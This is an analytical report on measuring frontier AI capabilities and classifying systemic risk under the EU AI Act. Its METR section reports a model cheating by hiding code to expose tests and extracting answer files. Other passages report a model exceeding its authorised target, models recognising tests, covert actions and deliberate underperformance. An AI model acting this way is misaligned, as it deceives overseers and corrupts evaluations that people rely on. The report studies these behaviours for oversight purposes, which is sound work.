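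A public institute could forecast how a new model will do on a test of some dangerous skill before running the test on it. The institute would first test a dozen open models and fit a curve relating their results to their general scores. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to fit their own curves of this kind. The test has to be one that some of the weaker models can partly pass, because scores of zero would not show how the skill rises with general ability. The institute would also have to repeat the tests as training methods change, in case a developer finds a way to teach the skill without improving the model's other abilities. Ruan and colleagues predicted results on ordinary benchmarks, so it is not yet clear how well this would work for a skill that developers try to keep out of their models.

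ADeLe could help predict whether a model can do a task that no model has attempted. An assessor would divide the task into steps, rate each step, and compare the ratings with the model's profile. The four domains that Burden and colleagues selected would not be enough, because they leave out planning and social interaction. An attacker who has to time an intrusion and deceive a night administrator needs both. ADeLe's published accuracy also comes from separate questions with known answers, whereas in a real attack early mistakes affect later steps.

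Another problem is that a model's ability level is defined by a 50% chance of success. That threshold suits a law about competent performance, but someone who can retry without being caught needs a much lower chance on each attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. A profile could therefore place a task well above a model's level even though the model is good enough for a patient attacker.

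## Why failing a test does not show that an ability is absent

DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom of the table that Hobbhahn and colleagues compiled because it ran out of tokens before answering, and unfinished answers scored nothing. It got only 7.1% of the GPQA-diamond science questions right, although each has four options and guessing would give about 25%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, came fifth with 55.1%, so R1's low score did not reflect a lack of scientific knowledge.

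Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the fault, but their staged procedure would have let the faulty result stand. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, below the first threshold of 65%, so the procedure would not have required further tests. More questions would not have helped either. R1's 14 correct answers out of 198 give a standard 95% interval of about 4% to 12%, which accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for a fault that affects all of them.

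Performance is what a model did in one test, and capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. A genuine success shows that the model has at least that much ability. A failure may mean that the ability is missing, but the model may also have run out of tokens, lacked a tool, misread the format or refused. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability. A lower bound is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class, but leaving it out requires an upper bound.

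### The software around the test

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. A model plays through a harness, the software that presents a task to the model and carries out its replies. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's flagship model scored at best 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

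With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew long. ARC Prize tested both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
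| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A model can stop benefiting from one kind of help and still gain a lot from another. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rises by 37 points between low and high effort but by only 8 more at maximum. Gains from longer reasoning typically flatten out like this, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. From those results alone, an assessor could reasonably have concluded that Astra's limit was not far above 63%. But Astra scored 99.9% with the other harness, and that run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

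ARC Prize publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

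OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it recommends the settings it uses in its own products. But ARC Prize's later results with Astra support OpenAI's finding.

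The AI Act's test of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another, which seems to favour a uniform harness. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that they don't need the best possible software around each model when they test agents, because they need only the differences between models. A uniform harness works for this if it holds every model back equally. The token limit that ruined R1's score didn't affect V3's, so it reversed the order of two models from the same developer.

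### What tools, training and time can add

Elicitation means bringing out the best performance a model can give, for example by supplying tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A test that allowed no code would not have shown that the model could make its own tools. For agent benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest providing at least a command line, a Python interpreter and an editing tool.

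Time to reason also matters. Researchers often express its effect through the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it is not allowed to write out any reasoning. Estimates for slightly older models that are allowed to reason run to many hours. The two kinds of estimate use different tasks, so dividing one by the other does not give the gain from reasoning.

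Fine-tuning can also raise scores a great deal, as it did for the 1.3-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, but it is hard to tell whether such training reveals an ability or teaches it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it without the password. Whether an ability was hidden or newly taught may not matter much to a regulator, because if a small amount of training is enough to produce a dangerous ability, anyone who has the weights can do that training.

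### When a model outgrows the test

To find an upper bound on a model's ability, an assessor needs tasks that the model fails for lack of ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates time horizons from software tasks of many lengths. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR brackets a model between easy tasks it can do and hard tasks it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

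Sol caused a different problem in June 2026, because it often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three ways of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
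| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row extends beyond five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for estimating how much honest programming a model can do but is less suitable for setting an upper bound on danger. Someone planning to attack a hospital's computers would want a model that finds and exploits weaknesses in the software around it, as Sol did when it cheated on METR's tests.

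METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations from November 2026 and describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are much longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failures like these leave room for the tests to measure further improvement, but they too may reflect poor elicitation rather than a missing ability.

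### Models and developers that hold back

A model can also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR likewise saw Sol reason about its test environment.

The best-known measurements are of how models behave when they think they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly, so part of the drop may have come from o3 getting better at recognising tests.

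Evidence that models hide abilities of their own accord is thinner. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could mislead. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, and says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

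Developers have a motive to hold back too, since a low score could spare them the duties that come with systemic risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider that a developer might train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks or run the tests badly on purpose. They would forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's results would count. They also expect reputation to deter cheating, because customers read a low score as a sign of a poor product. That deterrent is weaker if a developer can advertise results from its own harness and give the regulator results from a plainer one.

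### What no successes in 300 trials can rule out

Even with a perfect harness and an honest model, a test can miss something rare. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and an assessor sees no successes in $n$ independent attempts. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

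This is the 95% upper bound:

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound | Successes per million attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 1% per attempt, which is large for a model in wide use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a million of them tried the dangerous task once a week, they would make 700 attempts and, at a 1% success rate, succeed about seven times a week. An attacker who made 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

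The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is authorised to work on. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but the upper bound on Astra's true rate depends on the number of trials. After 50 trials in which Astra never went beyond its target, the bound would still be 5.8%.

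The formula also assumes the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If an assessor runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the model either can or can't do each task, the repetitions add almost no information. The effective sample size is then 30, and the bound is 9.5%. An attacker keeps rewording a request until something works, rather than choosing prompts at random.

A bound also applies only to the kind of task sampled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the agents its researchers use succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These are all technical tasks at one company, yet an assessor who sampled only one kind could misjudge the success rate on another by a factor of three.

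### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Assessors can learn more by measuring how close the model came to succeeding than by only counting successes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that a model would respond to each question in a sample with some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, assessors can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, even if the model would produce that text only once in a million tries.

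A few questions in any large sample are much more likely than the rest to produce the behaviour, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample grows. They fitted this pattern to a small sample and used it to predict the highest probabilities in larger ones. Suppose that one question in ten has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-1,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has halved while the questions became 100 times rarer. If it keeps halving at that rate, one question in 100,000 has about a 3% chance, and one in ten million about 18%. An assessor who asked 1,000 such questions once each would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but ten million users asking one question each would produce it around 65 times.

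The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as were in the sample. They improve on the rule of $3/n$, which gives the same bound whether the model nearly succeeded or never came close. But they still assume that later questions resemble those in the sample. They also work better for a single response than for a long attack, in which the model takes hundreds of steps and nobody can calculate the probability of success from its tokens.

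### When failure is good evidence

One reply is that assessors don't need certainty. If they try hard to elicit an ability and the model still falls far short, they can reasonably claim that it lacks the ability for now. For example, METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, as a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 in terms of its potential to automate AI research or copy itself beyond human control. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and saw no change in its architecture or training incentives that would affect these risks.

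The reply is sound when the assessor knows that the test works. The assessor can check this simply by including questions that the model can certainly answer, or by running another model of known ability through the same harness. R1 scored below what guessing would give, which anyone could have recognised as a sign of a fault. The reply is stronger if the model had every advantage an attacker could give it, including fine-tuning if the weights are public, and if its reasoning gives no sign that it was deliberately underperforming.

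Failure is also stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test is easier than the real task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic. Citing METR's own account, he points out that a computer can mark them all automatically, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will soon replace human workers. But the same differences can help set an upper bound on a model's ability. A model that can't break into a test network with no defenders and unlimited retries is unlikely to break into a hospital's network, where one mistake alerts the staff. The inference fails if the real attack has an easier route that the test left out, such as tricking the night administrator into giving away a password.

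A claim that an ability is absent also needs a safety margin and an expiry date, because elicitation improves after a model's release and new models follow quickly. Suppose that a certain danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours. The upper end of the confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was just under 6 hours. If that figure doubled every four months, the pace in METR's original chart, a series of similar models would reach 40 hours in about 11 months.

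For Sol, seven months later, the upper limit of the interval was 40 hours even with all cheating counted as failure. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and no longer on its own measurement. Some of the rise in the upper limit reflects a less precise test rather than a more capable model, and an assessor who needs an upper bound has to allow for both.

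## How capability relates to systemic risk

An assessor who knew all of a model's capabilities could say whether it was able to help someone shut down a hospital's computers. But the number of hospitals that would lose their computers because of it would still depend on who has the model, what its safeguards stop them from doing, and how well hospitals defend themselves.

A simple formula separates these factors. Suppose $N$ people want to carry out such an attack, and a share $s$ of them get the model's help in spite of its safeguards. An attacker succeeds with probability $q_1$ with that help and $q_0$ without it. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then

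$$N\,s\,(q_1-q_0)$$

The model's capability affects only $q_1$, which also depends on the defences. The figures below are invented, and every row is for the same model and 1,000 would-be attackers.

| Situation | Share who get help | Success with help | Success without it | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 100% | 5% | 1% | 40 |
| Safeguards stop 98% of attackers | 2% | 5% | 1% | 0.8 |
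| Anyone can download it, but hospitals have better defences | 100% | 2% | 0.5% | 15 |
| Anyone can download it, but an equally helpful model is already free | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The formula leaves out harms that come from several systems acting together. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just one part. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh apply this idea to AI in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. For example, if many banks used models with similar training data, the models might all react to bad news in the same way and make a crash worse. Testing a single model would not reveal this.

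Academic researchers use the term "systemic risk" even more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks discussed in 86 documents into 13 categories, including environmental damage, concentration of power and large-scale harm to animals. It does not assess how plausible the risks are. Many of these risks depend more on how society uses AI than on what any one model can do.

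### What the legal definition adds to capability

Under the AI Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the value chain. Each element requires evidence that capability tests don't provide.

The word "specific" is the hardest to interpret. If it excluded any kind of risk that less advanced models also pose, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. If the risk only had to come from something the most advanced models do, such as writing text, almost everything would qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this broader reading, but they think a middle one prevails, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. The middle reading fits both the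 Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity and Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

On the middle reading, a serious risk may not count as systemic. Suppose a leading model and an older one both raise an attacker's chance of disrupting a hospital from 1% to 5%. The danger is real, but it is not specific to high-impact capabilities because the older model creates it too. If the leading model instead raised the chance to 15%, the difference between the two models might be large enough for the risk to count as specific to those capabilities. An assessor therefore needs to know about older models as well as the one under assessment.

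"Impact on the EU market" could mean a purely economic impact or a broader one. The Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, gives some support to the economic reading. But an economic test would be odd for a model that discriminated against millions of people without much effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the market's legal structure, so that large-scale violations affect the market too. They admit that the wording doesn't resolve the question, since the Act still seems to require a separate effect on the market.

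Spreading through the value chain means that a problem in the model reaches the products built on it. If a hundred recruitment tools use the same model and it undervalues foreign qualifications, all hundred may do so. The effect depends on how many companies use the model and whether they correct for its faults. A single attacker who uses a model directly is a less clear case of this kind of spread, even if the attack is devastating, unless one counts the spread of the dangerous ability to many users and products.

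Recital 110 also lists influences on systemic risk that are partly or wholly separate from the model's capabilities. These include misuse, access to tools, how the provider releases the model, and whether users can remove its guardrails.

### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Article 51 has two possible readings. On the literal reading, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. Article 51(1) provides that a model "shall be classified" in this way if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, and high-impact capabilities are one of them. Under Recital 111, such capabilities are also a sufficient reason to consider that a model presents systemic risks. Hobbhahn and colleagues take the same view in the abstract of their study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

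Hacker and colleagues defend a purposive reading, which interprets the article in light of what the law is for. They argue that a model must also meet the definition of systemic risk. Otherwise, all of the most advanced models would be classified as posing systemic risk, even one that had near-perfect guardrails and posed no such risk. The separate definition in Article 3(65) would also add very little if capability alone determined the classification.

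Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that, exceptionally, a model that meets the capability condition does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provision would make little sense if high-impact capabilities always proved systemic risk. But the word "exceptionally", and the requirement that the provider make the argument, suggest that these capabilities are enough to establish systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. This reading probably reconciles the texts best. It differs from the purposive reading mainly in who has to produce the evidence, which matters a great deal when the evidence is this uncertain.

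Providers of models in the class must assess and reduce systemic risks, which obliges them to keep good guardrails in place. If near-perfect guardrails took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have that obligation and could weaken them. The Commission would then have to notice and bring the model back in. It seems safer to classify the model by the harm it could do without its safeguards and to treat the safeguards as a way of meeting the resulting duties.

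Hacker and colleagues would prefer to amend the Act so that it defines systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and states separately which models have to comply. The present text implies that less advanced models can't pose systemic risks at all. Hacker and colleagues give counterexamples, including image models well short of the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of others. A legislator may still have good reasons to regulate only some risky models, such as sparing small companies or giving everyone a clear rule.

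### Claude Mythos Preview and ordinary skill at code

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable frontier model up to then. The model was also unusually good at breaking into computers. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is plausible because someone who understands a complex program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it.

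The case supports the idea that a dangerous ability can be a new use of ordinary ones. It also shows how hard it is to predict the size of that ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the model's skill a "step-change" over earlier models. They were most worried by its ability to turn separate weaknesses into working attack tools and combine these into a complete attack. An assessor who knew only that the model was better at programming would have expected some improvement at hacking, but could not have calculated how much.

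The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities directly. One test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

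In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. The increase could easily be luck, since two equally good versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Better evidence of progress comes from a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. Epoch AI thinks much of the disagreement about the model arose because some benchmark results came from an early version that was only about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

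We can learn a lot about the model from these results, but much less about hospitals. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. In the April tests, the model also began with access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it is inside, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests give us an idea of the formula's $q_1$ for one kind of victim, but not of $N$ or $s$.

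Anthropic responded by restricting access to the model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before similar models became widely available. This lowers $s$ by keeping the model from most attackers. It should also lower $q_1$ and $q_0$ if the partners repair software that hospitals use. The ability to find weaknesses can therefore raise or lower the number of successful attacks, depending on who gets it first.

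On the literal reading of Article 51, restricting access to a model doesn't affect its classification, because the model's capabilities stay the same. On the purposive reading, a provider could argue that a model available only to vetted partners has no significant impact on the EU market. That argument would weaken with each new partner and would fail if someone stole the weights.

### ESM3 and danger without generality

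Qureshi and colleagues want the rules for systemic risk to cover ESM3, the protein model described earlier. They start from the "biorisk chain", a list of seven steps from intending a biological attack to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

Making several steps of an attack easier can make it much more likely to succeed, because the attacker has to succeed at every step. If each of seven independent steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would have a chance of about 0.8%. Raising four of them to 70% would increase it to 3%. But if one of the other three steps had only a 1% chance, the same help would raise the total from about 0.016% to 0.06%. The attack would become nearly four times as likely to succeed in both cases, but success would remain very improbable in the second.

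Practical obstacles therefore matter a great deal, but Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain compresses getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. They based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Their case establishes that the danger is worth investigating, but it does not establish how large the danger is.

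It is doubtful that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Its size and training fit Recital 98, and people can build it into many kinds of biological software, but it lacks the human language that the European Commission's guidelines use as a criterion. The guidelines include this criterion because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. They would exclude even a model that can sing if it could do only a narrow set of tasks. ESM3 can redesign a protein in five ways but can't answer a question about proteins, so it seems closer to the excluded models than to GPT-5.

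Even if the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, it could designate the model only if ESM3's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may surpass those models at protein design, but it couldn't take the examinations in Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score. The Commission would therefore have to decide that excellence in one dangerous field is equivalent to excellence across many. Annex XIII gives some support for such a decision because it mentions biological sequences.

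Compute is an especially poor guide here. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions of ESM3 only through its own interface, with safety filters. Anyone can download the smallest version and run it without those filters. A compute threshold would apply to the largest version first, although the smallest is the hardest to control.

Besides designation, Qureshi and colleagues suggest revising the guidelines so that a wide range of tasks within one field can count as generality. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can count as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose. The amendment would take much longer, but it addresses the problem more directly. Any danger from ESM3 would come from what it can do with proteins and would hardly depend on how many other things it can do. Adding biological models to the EU's export controls would help with users abroad but not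 with those inside the EU.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models raise a related worry, because a novice could ask one for the advice that an experienced biologist would give. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A high score means that the model can answer well-posed questions well, but a novice also has to know what to ask, recognise which answers matter and carry out delicate work by hand, often over weeks.

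In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether the models' knowledge helps in practice. Their randomised trial compared 153 novices working with or without language models from mid-2025, and found no significant gain on its main endpoint. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Hong and colleagues describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had at most about ten participants or lasted only a short time.

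A trial like this comes much closer to measuring $q_1-q_0$ than any benchmark does, because it compares what people achieve with and without the model. The result is good evidence that a model can outscore experts on written tests without making novices competent in the laboratory. Estimating the risk from benchmark scores alone would probably have overstated it.

The result does not show that the models gave no help. If the two groups were equal in size and 10% of the people without a model succeeded, a trial with 153 participants would detect a doubling to 20% only about 40% of the time. The models would have had to raise the success rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

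The finding also applies only to novices and to models that are now more than a year old. Experts might gain more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they already know most of what the model could tell them. The case of Mythos Preview is different because a model can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, so a test of the model alone is fairly close to a real attack. In biology, a person has to act on what the model provides, and a test of the model alone leaves out that step, where most attempts may fail.

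### Reach as a separate criterion

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on what it can do. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study, is mainly about bias. A chat assistant might present political issues in a slanted way, reinforce gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or assume that everyone shares American customs. If it changed the mind of one user in 1,000 on some issue, it would change ten minds among 10,000 users and 20,000 among 20 million.

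Röttger and colleagues think the risks from a model's wide use are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, since wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also think wide use is almost certainly causing harm already. This harm comes from ordinary use, so keeping malicious people away from the model would not prevent it.

They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Counting indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, which would make the number useless to a regulator. But the definition leaves out some people whom a biased model could harm, such as job applicants whose letters it ranks.

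Whoever makes a model available would report three figures each month:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
- internet addresses that did so without registering;
- customers who did so through a programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model.

The authority would then add up the reports for each model. Suppose a developer's own app has 2 million registered users and 300,000 unregistered ones, and its API has 400 customers. One of those customers runs a chat service with 1.5 million users. The developer would report 2,300,400 and the chat service 1.5 million, for a total of about 3.8 million. Counting only the developer's figures would miss the chat service's users, a large part of the total. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

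The study rejects easier ways of counting a model's monthly users in the EU. Downloads and social media mentions measure popularity, which doesn't show how many people there used the model last month. Surveys fail because most people don't know which model is behind the service they use. Only those who run the service have the numbers, and the study leaves open whether the Act lets the Commission demand them every month.

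Röttger and colleagues do not set thresholds, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed among models. They expect that companies would have to report once they had thousands of users, and that reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions. The second figure is far above the 10,000 registered business users at which Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market, although each business may have many customers of its own. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not their technology is advanced.

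Reach still can't replace capability under the present definition. Recital 111 treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but a recital cannot override a law's articles. It is also unclear what classification would achieve, since one of the duties it brings, protecting a model's weights from theft, does nothing about the model's political slant. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the other duties are general enough to apply, so a provider's risk assessment could include tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous abilities.

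### What safety benchmarks can show

A regulator could also test for harmful behaviour directly. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability benchmarks to decide which models to classify as posing systemic risk. A capability benchmark might measure how much chemistry a model knows, while a safety benchmark measures how often it gives dangerous answers when asked. A model of middling ability that readily helps attackers would stand out on the safety benchmark but not on the capability benchmark.

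AILuminate, made by the industry group MLCommons, is one such test. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A model's failure rate provides some evidence about $s$, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, but $s$ could be much higher because attackers can keep rewording their requests.

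A good score is also hard to interpret because the model may have refused to give dangerous answers or may not have known them. A little fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and the next version of the model may know the answers. A fixed set of questions also can't cover every harmful use, and skilled attackers can find ways around whatever the benchmark checks. Vanschoren therefore wants human experts to attack the models as well, and providers to keep monitoring them after release.

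The available benchmarks cover the main risks unevenly. Vanschoren considers the benchmarks for cybersecurity quite mature, but those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations. Many test something very specific, and many use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

Some safety benchmarks may also add little information to a capability score. Richard Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions partly measures how much the model knows. A more capable model would look safer on such a test, even if it had also become more useful to an attacker. Before using the test as a second criterion, a regulator should check whether it distinguishes between models of equal general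 capability.

To save money, Vanschoren would give the full safety tests only to models that pass an initial capability screen, show warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or are meant for high-risk fields. This weakens the main advantage of his proposal, because a model with modest general scores that is unusually likely to help with cyberattacks might never get the test that would reveal this, unless its provider intended it for a high-risk field. Testing every general-purpose model with a short set of hostile prompts for each major risk would cost more than the capability screen alone, but it might let the regulator catch such a model.

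## How regulators and developers decide without certainty

A regulator who waits for certainty about a model is still making a decision, because the model stays unclassified in the meantime. The regulator can wrongly classify a harmless model as posing systemic risk (a false alarm) or fail to classify a dangerous one (a miss). A sensible decision depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how bad each error would be.

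### Two kinds of error

Suppose that one in ten of the models that come up for assessment poses a systemic risk. A test catches 80% of the risky models and clears 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe models | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Of the 170 models that test positive, 80 (47%) are risky. Of the 830 that test negative, 20 (2.4%) are risky. So even with a fairly good test, a model that tests positive is slightly more likely to be safe than risky, because safe models far outnumber risky ones.

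Let $p$ be the probability that a model is risky once the result is known, $M$ the cost of missing a risky model, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Classifying the model is the better choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 50%, and the regulator should not classify even the models that tested positive. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cutoff is 4.8%, and the regulator should classify only the models that tested positive. If it is 100 times as bad, the cutoff is about 1%, and the regulator should classify even the models that tested negative. In this example, the test changes the decision only if a miss is between about 1.1 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm.

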